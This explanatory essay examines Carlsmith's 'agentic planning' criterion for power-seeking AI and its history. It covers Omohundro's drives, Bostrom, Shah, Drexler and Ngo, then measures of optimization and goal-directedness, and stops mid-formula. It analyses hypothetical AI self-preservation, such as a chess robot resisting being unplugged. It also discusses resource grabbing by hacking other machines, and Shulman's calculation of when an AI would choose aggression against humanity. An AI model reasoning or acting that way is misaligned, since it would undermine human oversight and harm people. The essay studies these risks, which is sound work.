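# Agentic Planning as a Criterion for Dangerous AI Systems

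## What agentic planning means

Agentic planning means making and executing plans, based on a model of the world, in pursuit of objectives. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined the term this way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where it helps identify the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that might one day take power away from humanity. A person who plans a trip and then takes it is engaging in agentic planning, but a thermostat or a forest fire is not.

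Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. Advanced capability means that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. Strategic awareness means that it plans with a model of the world accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. The second premise is that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems. The third is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. The fourth is that some deployed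 systems will seek power in this way, together causing perhaps more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

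Agentic planning matters most at the fourth premise. Nobody in the scenario tells the systems to seek power, so the argument has to explain why they would. The proposed explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that resources, influence and continued operation are useful for a very wide range of objectives. But this usefulness explains behaviour only where something takes account of it. Nuclear contamination, Carlsmith's contrasting example, is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but it is not trying to spread. Systems with agentic planning choose actions by what they lead to, so the usefulness of power can cause them to seek it. Carlsmith leaves aside systems that might come to value power for its own sake, which would need a different argument.

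### The parts of the definition

In Carlsmith's fuller statement, the system (a) uses a model of the world that represents how actions cause outcomes, and (b) uses that model to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by certain criteria, which may be quite complicated. Those criteria are its objectives. The system must then carry out the actions it selected.

The central example of agentic planning is a person planning and then taking a trip from New York to San Francisco. The traveller knows roughly what each option would lead to. A flight arrives the same day, a train takes several days, and both require a ticket. The traveller also has criteria, such as arriving before Friday without spending too much. After comparing the predicted results, the traveller chooses the flight and works out the smaller steps: buying the ticket, checking the departure time, and getting up early enough to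 pack. One way to find these steps is to work backwards from the outcome. Being in San Francisco requires being on the plane, which requires being at the airport, and so on until the chain reaches something the traveller can do now.

For more on this two-part picture, Carlsmith refers readers to *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The entry connects the two parts by saying that such an agent chooses one action over another because it forecasts that the first will lead to an outcome it prefers. It also lists what an observer assumes when predicting what such an agent will do. In the traveller's case, someone who predicts a ticket purchase assumes that the traveller can forecast what happens with and without a ticket, that the traveller forecasts being in San Francisco with one and in New York without one, that the traveller prefers San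 Francisco, and that this comparison determines what the traveller does. If any of these assumptions is missing, the prediction loses its basis. For example, someone who longs to be in San Francisco may still not buy a ticket if they don't know that airlines require one.

Execution is the easiest part to overlook. In a 2025 essay on the conditions for dangerous power-seeking, Carlsmith made it a separate requirement, meaning that a system's later behaviour has to be coherent enough to carry out the plan instead of dropping it for some other priority. People often fail at this, as when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then do not go.

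Carlsmith writes of selecting "actions/outputs/policies", because software can act by printing text or by adopting a standing rule. A policy is a rule that determines which action a system takes in each situation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a = π(z), where π is the policy, z the system's internal state and a the resulting action. In training, an AI model learns from data as an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a system for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. A language model is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and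 interact with its environment to pursue goals, with little or no human oversight.

A language model is different from a world model, which is whatever in a system represents how actions lead to outcomes. A language model is a program that may or may not contain a world model. "AI agent", as the glossary defines it, also differs from "agentic planner". The glossary defines an AI agent by what it does and how little supervision it gets, whether or not it chooses its actions by predicting their results. Carlsmith's definition depends only on whether the system chooses its actions this way, regardless of supervision.

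### The "close enough" standard

People sometimes dispute whether humans do anything like (a) and (b), let alone run an algorithm of that form. Carlsmith doesn't try to settle this. His definition only needs humans to do something close enough to (a) and (b) to justify predicting their behaviour, at least some of the time, with (a) and (b) in mind. He holds AI systems to the same standard. They can use any algorithm or form of representation, as long as what they do is similar enough to (a) and (b), at some level of abstraction, to support the same sort of prediction.

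If an airline cancels a traveller's flight to San Francisco, an observer who knows where the traveller wants to go and what the traveller knows about other flights can predict a new booking without knowing anything about neurons. The observer can also distinguish kinds of failure. A traveller who turns up at the wrong airport presumably still wants to reach San Francisco but has a false belief, while one who gets a refund and goes home has probably changed objectives. By Carlsmith's standard, a machine is close enough to an agentic planner if its behaviour can be predicted and explained in this way.

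He also speaks as though agentic planners *actually* use models to choose plans, rather than merely behaving as if they did. He justifies this by saying that any remaining difference is, by hypothesis, irrelevant to prediction. The strength of that justification depends on which predictions one has in mind, because two systems can behave alike in every situation anyone has observed and still behave differently in a new one. An argument about powerful systems in unprecedented circumstances depends on predictions about new situations, so it would be too generous to read "close enough" as "has looked like planning so far".

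Plenty of human behaviour falls short of the paradigm. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is a reflex, an if-then rule in the nervous system, and Carlsmith allows that much of life may be closer to this than to planning a trip. But he is wary of drawing the line according to whether a behaviour consists of instincts or rules of thumb, because all complex thought, including trip-planning, consists of many simpler steps. Finding simple steps inside a system therefore does not show that it isn't planning. The system's behaviour as a whole has to be compared with the paradigm, and it can be more or less similar in several respects, such as how sophisticated its models are and how flexible its plans are.

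### What the definition does not assume

Carlsmith wrote partly in response to stricter notions of agency, and he lists what agentic planning does not presuppose. Several items concern objectives. For example, a planner does not need to contain an objective function, an explicit formula that scores outcomes. The traveller prefers some trips to others without having such a formula.

Nor does Carlsmith assume that "maximizing expected utility" is a helpful description of every planner. That phrase has a precise meaning in the theory of reinforcement learning. In Murphy's textbook treatment, the agent's task is to choose the policy π for which

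V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

is as large as possible. Here R is the reward for taking an action in a given state, the sum runs over all the steps up to a final step T, and E is the average over the ways events might unfold, weighted by their probability. A system that computed this quantity for every policy and took the best would be a very pure case of (a) and (b). But a traveller who books the first tolerable fare, without checking the others, has also used a model to pick an action with a good enough outcome, and that is enough.

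The objectives can also be complicated, short-lived or different from one situation to the next. A system may have objectives only when someone gives it a task. It may plan toward a single action, and, like humans, it may do other things without planning. This breadth makes the property a weaker sign of danger. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. Extra computing power might help in principle, but the system may not have time to get any by hacking. Such a system plans but has little reason to seek power, so Carlsmith treats a long enough time horizon as a separate condition from planning.

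An agentic planner can consist of many interacting parts, none of which is itself an agentic planner. Carlsmith's toy example is a company that automates the strategic work of its chief executive. One program predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings. Another generates plans that the first predicts will do well, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a given plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into sub-tasks and hands them to further programs. The combined system is designed to raise the company's earnings within the law, though no single component has that goal. Developers today often surround a language model with what Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding, additional software that lets the model plan ahead and interact with the world. Inspecting the language model alone could therefore miss planning that the whole product does. Humans can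 perform some of the sub-tasks, which may serve as a check on the system, though Carlsmith expects pressure to automate those sub-tasks as the rest of the system gets faster.

The definition does not require a body or any particular set of opportunities to act. A system that can only answer questions can qualify, because it can choose its answers for their effects. Plans for dividing up internal resources while working on a problem also count. Carlsmith does not require that a system be able to modify itself or keep learning after deployment, and he does not assume that it is easy to tell whether a system is planning.

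### Which systems count

Carlsmith's examples show where he draws the boundary more clearly than his general wording does. He counts AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play board games, and their successor MuZero, which also plays Atari video games. All three look ahead. Before moving, AlphaGo searches through candidate moves and the likely replies, estimates how good the resulting positions are for its side, and plays the move with the best result. This matches (a) and (b) almost exactly, with winning as the criterion. Murphy classifies all three programs as planning at decision time, but notes that MuZero learns its model of the game, while the earlier two use one supplied by their designers. Carlsmith accepts either kind of model. He also includes various self-driving cars, with the caveat that this depends on his understanding of how they work. He describes them as combining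 long-range route planning, based on a fairly impoverished model of the world, with short-term predictions of what will happen on the road.

The Go program AlphaGo plans agentically, but agentic planning is only one of the three properties that define an APS system. Another is strategic awareness. A strategically aware planner could predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use that knowledge in making its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board, so it cannot represent either situation.

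Thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random do not count as agentic planners. Some of them reliably produce a particular result, which makes them good test cases. A fire tends to spread and get around minor obstacles, and Carlsmith notes that it meets many proposed definitions of agency. It doesn't meet his, because nothing in a fire represents the results of spreading or selects a direction based on them. A bottle cap keeps the drink in the bottle, but it was the designer who foresaw this. A thermostat is a slightly harder case, since it responds to information and has something like a target. But an ordinary one reacts only to the present temperature; it does not predict what the room would be like with the heating on and with it off, and compare the two. The twitching robot acts, but not for any purpose. Cases like these are part of why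 Carlsmith prefers the word "planning" to "trying", since people readily say that a microwave is trying to warm their food but hardly anyone would say that it plans to.

In 2021 Carlsmith left two prominent systems unclassified. One was AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, which can look like thinking ahead, but it does not run the kind of look-ahead search that AlphaGo runs before each move. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning over many games chooses its actions directly. Carlsmith considered it an open question whether that network had learned to represent the long-term consequences of its actions or was repeating what had worked before. Arbital's entry gives the second possibility for a program that learns the much simpler game of Pong.

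The other was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which learned by predicting text that humans had written. Carlsmith could imagine such a system doing something like agentic planning as it generated text, but he thought the outputs available at the time did not necessarily show whether it did. He was similarly unsure how much many animals plan. He took the uncertainty about these systems as a caution against arguing that AI will need a capability for a task because humans use it for that task. One might have guessed in advance, for example, that writing complex code or playing StarCraft would require high-level planning. He observed that such inferences have a poor track record.

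By 2025 Carlsmith was more confident about the newest systems. He judged that AI agents could already plan, that planning drove their behaviour, and that they executed their plans coherently enough and cared about outcomes, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to say whether they considered plans for seizing power, or looked far enough ahead for such plans to be worthwhile. On his reading, the first half of the question about language-based systems, whether any of them plan at all, had an answer within four years, though this does not settle whether GPT-3 could plan.

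Generating plans is not enough for agentic planning. Carlsmith imagines giving a system like GPT-3 the opening words of a document that presents an excellent business plan. The system might continue with a very good plan, but this would be agentic planning only if it produced the text in order to promote its own objectives. The 2025 essay explains that the model does not choose its words by predicting what will happen once someone reads them and preferring that result to others. The plan's goal of making a profit plays no part in selecting the text. Likewise, in the automated company, the whole arrangement is a planner in Carlsmith's sense, but the program that drafts the plans is not. He therefore distinguishes the capability for agentic planning from planning-driven behaviour, which results from the system's own planning on the occasion in question. The argument about power requires planning-driven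 behaviour, and a system might be very skilled at planning without using that skill to decide what to do.

Carlsmith did not think he had made these ideas precise. He named "muddyness about abstractions in this vicinity" as one of his top candidates for how arguments like his might mislead, and he expected many of the concepts to change as people gained experience with advanced AI. He kept them because he thought something like them underlies much of the worry about misaligned AI. One can discuss systems that cause catastrophes without mentioning objectives or plans, but then one needs some other reason to expect the catastrophes, and he thought the case was strongest when it relies on planning.

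The business plan illustrates the danger he had in mind. Someone could accept that AI systems plan, since they write excellent plans, and then that planners have reasons to seek power, since they choose actions for their consequences. Each step sounds reasonable, but "plan" means something different in each, so it does not follow that AI systems have reasons to seek power.

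## How agency became central to arguments about AI risk

Carlsmith's definition came late in a long argument about which AI systems might take power without being told to. From 2007 onwards, several authors described such systems, and most assumed much more than an ability to plan. They pictured a rational agent in the economist's sense, or a system that would turn itself into one. Critics questioned that picture in 2018 and 2019, and later writers tried to define these systems in ways that kept the concern but assumed less about the machine.

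### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. His argument assumes little about the system. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short presentation he gave in Memphis in March 2008, describes an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal or the system's design.

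Stephen Omohundro's example in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) is a robot that plays chess. He argues that the robot will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play chess while unplugged. It will also try to break into other machines, because more computing power would help it play. Nobody gave the robot these aims, but its goal of playing chess gives it no reason to avoid them.

So far this is close to what Carlsmith later called agentic planning. The robot forecasts a future in which it is unplugged, ranks that future low and acts on the comparison. But Omohundro went on to claim that such a system would remake itself as the rational agent of economic theory. A system that can alter its own software has a strong reason to improve it, because the gains would last for the rest of its existence. But a change that subtly altered its goals would last just as long, and could be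 disastrous by its present goals. The system therefore has reason to study itself and to spell out its goals, which its programmers may have left buried in complicated code. If it has more than one goal, it must also weigh them against each other, as a robot that plays both chess and checkers must decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. A utility function settles this by giving each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

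The last step uses a theorem from economics, which says that an agent can be exploited into losing resources for nothing it values unless it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility by its own probability estimates. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person would drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. In markets and natural selection, agents are put at a disadvantage only by inconsistencies that a competitor is currently exploiting. A system examining its own design could look for every possible inconsistency, and would remove those that did not take too many resources to fix. Omohundro therefore expected very different designs to converge on the same rational architecture, a claim he also made in *The nature of self-improving artificial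 intelligence* (2007).

Omohundro derived further drives from this. The system will guard its utility function, because a chess robot that came to value checkers would play less chess. It will also protect itself from damage and acquire space, time, matter and energy, which help with almost any goal. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) groups the drives into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. He allowed for some exceptions. One, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, is a system that makes itself value retribution and lets its opponents see this, so that they believe its threats.

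The argument about unplugging doesn't need the theorem. A robot with inconsistent preferences between chess and checkers would still miss all its future games if someone switched it off, and could work that out. The theorem supports the more ambitious predictions that the system's goals will stay fixed and that systems of every design will end up alike.

Omohundro's chess robot does need a world model that includes its own power supply. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University research blog, objects that a chess program's goals have meaning only inside the space of chess positions it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro was writing about machines that can reason about their own hardware, so the objection limits the scope of his argument without refuting it. Carlsmith sets a similar limit by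 separately requiring strategic awareness.

Having a reason to take resources is still some way from causing a catastrophe. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AI systems that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. For such a system, a lower chance of success also means a weaker motive to try. What matters is how the system values cooperation compared with the gamble of aggression. Let p be the probability that aggression succeeds, and let S, F and C be the value to the AI of success, failure and cooperation. Aggression is the better choice only if

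pS + (1 − p)F > C, or equivalently p > (C − F)/(S − F).

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 40. The AI should attack only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 40%. If people could offer it a deal worth 90, that threshold would rise to 90%. Shulman therefore suggested building systems whose demands can be met with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning.

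Shulman describes the dangerous system more specifically than Omohundro does. It has to be capable enough that fighting is worth the risk, given what it could get peacefully. But Shulman still treats the system as a maximiser of expected utility, since it decides whether to fight by calculating expected utility.

### Bostrom's superintelligent agent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out how to reach a given goal). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of this skill could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island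 of Boracay.

Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality" because some philosophers think that certain goals are irrational in themselves. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, which is what makes an agent effective. Bostrom's thesis could also survive the discovery of moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, because a system might plan very well but lack the faculty needed to appreciate those facts.

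The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are logically possible, not which ones people will build. Bostrom added the instrumental convergence thesis, a refinement of Omohundro's drives, to address how such agents would behave. He listed five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and an agent can pursue something as a means without one, as people do when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

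More importantly, Bostrom disputed Omohundro's argument that the threat of exploitation would push systems towards full rationality. He replied that an agent with inconsistent probability estimates loses money only if it meets a clever bookmaker and agrees to bet. It can refuse all bets instead of working to make its beliefs consistent. Bostrom saw no strong general reason for agents to remove every inconsistency, so his account did not require them all to become ideal economic agents.

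However, maximisation matters again when Bostrom explains how a modest goal could lead an agent to keep acquiring resources. Suppose an agent only wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. If nothing else has higher expected utility, it will go on checking and acquiring resources for more checks. A non-maximising agent that was content to be 99% sure would stop.

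Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined superintelligence, in a line that Carlsmith quotes, as an intellect far better than people at thinking in nearly every field that matters. That definition does not mention agency. But *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) summarised the book's concern by describing superintelligent systems that "autonomously make and execute plans", which is nearly Carlsmith's later wording. The paper's mathematical model assumes much more, namely an agent that has a utility function over states of the universe and takes the best strategy available to it. At this stage, the informal description of the dangerous system referred to planning while the mathematics used utility maximisation, and there was little discussion of whether the two were the same.

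Much of the criticism at the time concerned what powerful AI systems would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares collect several examples. Mark Waser argued that intelligent systems would have to become ethical because cooperation and trade are also useful. J. Storrs Hall expected them to behave well in order to gain from trade, and Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. The critics who changed the definition asked instead whether the mathematics of rationality implies anything about goals, and whether advanced AI would consist of agents at all.

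### Shah and Drexler

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah disputed the inference from rationality to goals. His objection, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates it, begins with an observation others had made before: any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, given some utility function. The construction is simple. Take any policy π, however pointless, and let h stand for a complete history of what the system observes and does. Define

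U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would choose, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows a policy π is certain to get the highest possible utility if the utility function ranks the behaviour π produces highest. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Some utility function assigns the highest utility to exactly those twitches, so the robot counts as a perfect maximiser. This does not imply that the robot wants to twitch as much as possible or would resist being unplugged. If it broke down and lay still, a utility function that ranked that history highest would fit its behaviour just as well.

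The same device can justify the route of Omohundro's traveller, who drives from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back. The trip wastes fuel if the traveller cares about which city they are in, but it may be exactly what they want if they care about the whole itinerary. The theorem doesn't determine which is true, because it puts no limit on what the utility function may be about.

This left a gap in the argument. Predicting that a system will seek resources requires a separate reason to think it pursues outcomes in the world that resources would help bring about. Such reasons may exist. If developers train a system by scoring the results it achieves, training will tend to weed out behaviour that goes in circles, but support for this claim has to come from facts about training. Shah's objection showed that the theorem could not establish that advanced AI would have goals, and left open whether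 it would.

*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that every system can be described as a maximiser and considers when that description is useful. If it is useful to model a system as maximising expected utility, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is using the model. A utility function fitted to a system's past twitches doesn't help predict the next one. Katja Grace's reply for AI Impacts holds that coherence arguments still push systems towards goal-directed behaviour, since a system with inconsistent preferences can do better by its own standards if it makes them consistent. That seems right for a system that already has preferences about outcomes, but it doesn't explain where those preferences come from. The appeal to useful modelling proved more durable, and Carlsmith's "close enough" standard also depends on whether a description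 supports predictions.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that advanced AI needed to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observed that studies of superintelligence had typically treated it as a rational, utility-directed agent, an idealisation first developed for human decision makers. He proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems and what the systems do.

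In the slides for his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argues that research and development produces AI systems that provide services by performing tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can increasingly automate it. This leads to recursive improvement in the technology and eventually to services for every task, including developing new services. If someone needed translations from a language that no existing system handled, for example, a development service could build a translator. The system as a whole could learn to do anything a single general agent could do, even if no part of it had plans for the future of the world. Agents would be among the available products, but the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* entry quotes Drexler's denial that agents are "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

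This challenges the assumption that a superintelligence would be an agent, which Omohundro and Bostrom had mostly taken for granted. It does not imply that a superintelligent agent would be safe. Anyone arguing that advanced AI would be dangerous now had to explain why people would build agents, or why agency would appear even if they did not mean to build it.

### From utility functions to traits and plans

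Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, took both objections seriously. After several months of conversations with Drexler, he wrote in a blog post, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), that the ideas were important but that he doubted many of the conclusions. In 2020 Ngo published an account of agency without utility functions. He agreed that the formalism was so broad that it ruled out practically nothing, and he thought it a poor fit for systems that pursue a goal badly. For example, a traveller who misreads the timetable is still trying to get to San Francisco, though their choices may be far from optimal.

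Ngo focused on the kind of thinking a system does and proposed six traits of agency, including planning and the scale of a system's goals. Each is a matter of degree, and a system might score high on one and low on another, so it can fall short of full agency in many ways. On this view, Bostrom's instrumental convergence leads to a dangerous pursuit of influence only in agents that have goals large enough in scale to benefit from influence and that follow those goals to extreme conclusions.

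Ngo also moved partway towards Drexler's view. He argued that agency would arise only if training selected for it, not simply from high intelligence. A system could keep getting better at answering questions without acquiring goals of its own. But he thought that training in complex, competitive environments might well select for agency, and that economic pressure would favour such training. He added that a group of AI systems could have more of the relevant traits than any of its members, so dividing the work among many services would not guarantee safety.

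Carlsmith considered his analysis closer to Ngo's than to any other. He tried not to rely on models of "utility function maximization", and he named Shah and Drexler among the people whose objections he wanted to take into account. He kept one central requirement, planning on the basis of a world model, rather than Ngo's profile of six traits. He also listed what he was not assuming, and several items respond to Drexler, including one that allows a planner to consist of parts that do not plan.

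Carlsmith took up Drexler's main challenge in his second premise. He asked whether people would have strong incentives to make advanced AI agentic, rather than assuming that it would be, and he acknowledged reasons they might not. Translating languages and classifying proteins did not seem to require planning, at least at the level of performance of the time. Specialised systems might need less of it, and the risks themselves were a reason to build something else. He thought it possible that APS systems would not matter very much. He also dropped other parts of the earlier arguments. His systems could fall well short of Bostrom's superintelligence, and they did not have to improve themselves, whereas Omohundro's reasoning began with self-improvement.

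These changes made the argument more believable, but they also made it harder to draw firm conclusions from it. One can deduce that an agent that maximises expected utility, with a goal of making 32 paperclips, will keep checking that it has made them as long as no better option is available. To predict whether a planner in Carlsmith's sense would do the same, one would have to know how sure it wants to be, how far ahead it looks, and whether it considers acquiring more resources at all. The category's boundary is also vaguer. Carlsmith could exclude thermostats and forest fires, but he could not say whether AlphaStar belonged.

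The change in definition lost less precision than it might seem. The older definition was exact on paper, but if Shah is right, everything satisfies it, even a twitching robot. The newer definition is vague but more useful, because it excludes things like forest fires.

Some writers, among them Tom Adamczewski, Ben Garfinkel and at one point Ngo, suggested that the case for AI risk had shifted or drifted. Carlsmith saw some truth in this, but he thought the basic argument was still that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and might have reason to disempower people if their objectives were problematic. Omohundro's example of a chess robot supports Carlsmith's view. In Omohundro's argument, the robot resists being unplugged because of what it predicts, and this point comes before the theorem about rational agents.

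### The dangerous system in 2025

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. This restates Bostrom's "skill at prediction and planning" in plainer words, but their account of an AI's goals differs more from his. *Instrumental Convergence*, in the book's online supplement, describes a hypothetical young superintelligence that cares about perhaps ten million strange things, where happy, free humans would not be the best way to fulfil any of them. It would prefer to share the universe with as few rival superintelligences as possible, because sharing would leave fewer resources for preferences that nothing can fully satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would have to program this in, because they expect it of almost any intelligence that understands its surroundings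 and its own position well enough.

Soares had co-written the 2016 model, which used an explicit utility function, but this argument does not need one. The insatiable preferences serve the same purpose as endless checking in Bostrom's paperclip example, because a system that has them can always use more resources. The prediction therefore depends less on strict maximisation, but it assumes a good deal about the system's preferences and would not apply to a planner with small, easily satisfied goals.

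In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors describe the dangerous system as a generalist agent that can plan, act and pursue goals on its own across almost all the tasks that people can perform. They treat agency as something developers can choose to leave out, and propose a non-agentic alternative. On this point they are closer to Drexler than to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect dangerous preferences to accompany sufficient intelligence.

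Even people who reject parts of the older argument still focus on agency. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, treats the possibility that artificial agents will seek power as a leading reason for concern, and cites a literature that runs from Bostrom's 2012 paper through Carlsmith's report. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the drive to self-improve, on which Omohundro based much of his argument, but still uses the language of maximising to describe AI systems that are "agentic and able to undertake complex courses to maximize their objective functions".

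In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality "quite well" after four years, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. He had treated agents as an optional product, but by 2025, as Bengio and co-authors observed, the leading companies were increasingly focused on building them. This supports Carlsmith's premise that people would have strong incentives to build systems that plan. It does not show that intelligence brings agency with it, since the companies were developing agents on purpose.

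## How planning differs from goal-directedness, optimization power and consequentialism

An AI agent's consistent success at its tasks does not by itself show that it plans. Writers on AI risk use three other concepts closely related to agentic planning. Optimization power measures how improbably good a result is. Goal-directedness measures how well a goal explains or predicts behaviour. Consequentialist cognition means choosing an action because of a prediction that it will lead to a preferred outcome, and is unrelated to consequentialism, the moral theory. A good planner usually has all three, so people can easily conclude from a system's good results that it must have planned them.

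### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and some way of counting them. For an outcome x,

OP(x) = −log₂( number of outcomes ranked at least as high as x / number of all possible outcomes ).

The unit is the bit. Each extra bit means that a random pick would be half as likely to turn out this well.

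Suppose a maze has ten forks in a row, each with a left and a right branch. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endpoints, and only one is the exit. Reaching the exit scores −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits of optimization power. A robot that works out the route from a map scores 10 bits, and so does a robot that follows a stored list of ten turns without representing where they lead, so these scores can't distinguish the two. If someone moves the exit and updates the map, the robot with the map scores 10 bits again. The robot with the list reaches a dead end and scores 0, because every endpoint is now at least as good as the one it reaches.

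Planning does not guarantee a high score either. A robot with a misprinted map could plan its route carefully, follow it exactly and still score 0.

Simple counting works only if all outcomes are equally likely to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least as well if the system did nothing or took some standard action. The score therefore depends heavily on the default. One reader of the post pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The same reader imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, though it takes no more effort or thought. The reader objected that the measure is "behaviorist" because it depends only on the result, not on how the system got there. Whether or not this is a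 defect in a measure of optimization, it means the measure can't serve as a test for planning.

The choice of ranking is also a problem. Any sequence of thirty coin flips scores 30 bits on a ranking that puts exactly that sequence first. Yudkowsky's remedy is to count the bits needed to describe the goal. Writing the sequence down takes 30 bits, so supposing that a mind wanted it doesn't shorten the description. Attributing a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of what happens and no simpler description would do. For a coin that always lands heads, "the coin always comes up heads" is enough, without adding that the coin wants to. This test excludes cases like Shah's twitching robot, whose supposed goal is just a list of its twitches. It doesn't exclude the robot with the stored list, because "it goes to the exit" is a short and accurate description of what that robot does.

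### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines optimization by robustness instead of improbability. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, which Flint calls the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the program arrives at the same answer. Similarly, if a vandal removes some walls from a house under construction, the building team puts them back. But when balls are bouncing around a billiard table, moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

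This account handles the bottle cap, which Daniel Filan had raised as a problem for some definitions of optimization. The water in a closed bottle occupies a tiny share of the places it could be, so the cap may count as an optimizer under a measure based on improbability. But if a water molecule gets out, it doesn't tend to go back in, so the bottle is not an optimizing system under this account.

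But many things that don't plan also qualify as optimizing systems. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from either side. A tree keeps growing towards its full size after losing branches, and can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down. Flint accepts both as examples, and describes optimizing systems as a wider class than goal-directed agents.

Planning can make such a system more robust. A barrier halfway down the valley stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The robot also makes the system easy to retarget, because a planner's objectives are to some extent separate from its knowledge of the world. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells might make it carry the ball to the top of the valley instead, while no comparably small change to the valley would do that. But being easy to retarget doesn't show that a system plans, since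 turning the dial on a thermostat, which does not plan, retargets a heated room just as easily.

A planner can also fail Flint's test. If the robot with the map works out its ten turns and then drives them blind, it is executing a plan, but one push in the wrong place will send it to a dead end. The two definitions also apply to different things. Flint considers the robot, the ball and the valley together, and thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part is doing the optimizing. Carlsmith's definition is about the AI system alone and how it chooses what to do.

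### Measuring goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on this idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

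The goal takes the form of a utility function U. A system may pursue U badly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that is possible by the standard of U. For each level they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects ("maximum entropy"), so that the model assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. Let Π_U be the set of all these policies. For a system with policy π that makes a single choice D among n actions after observing S,

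MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ log π′(D | S) − log(1/n) ].

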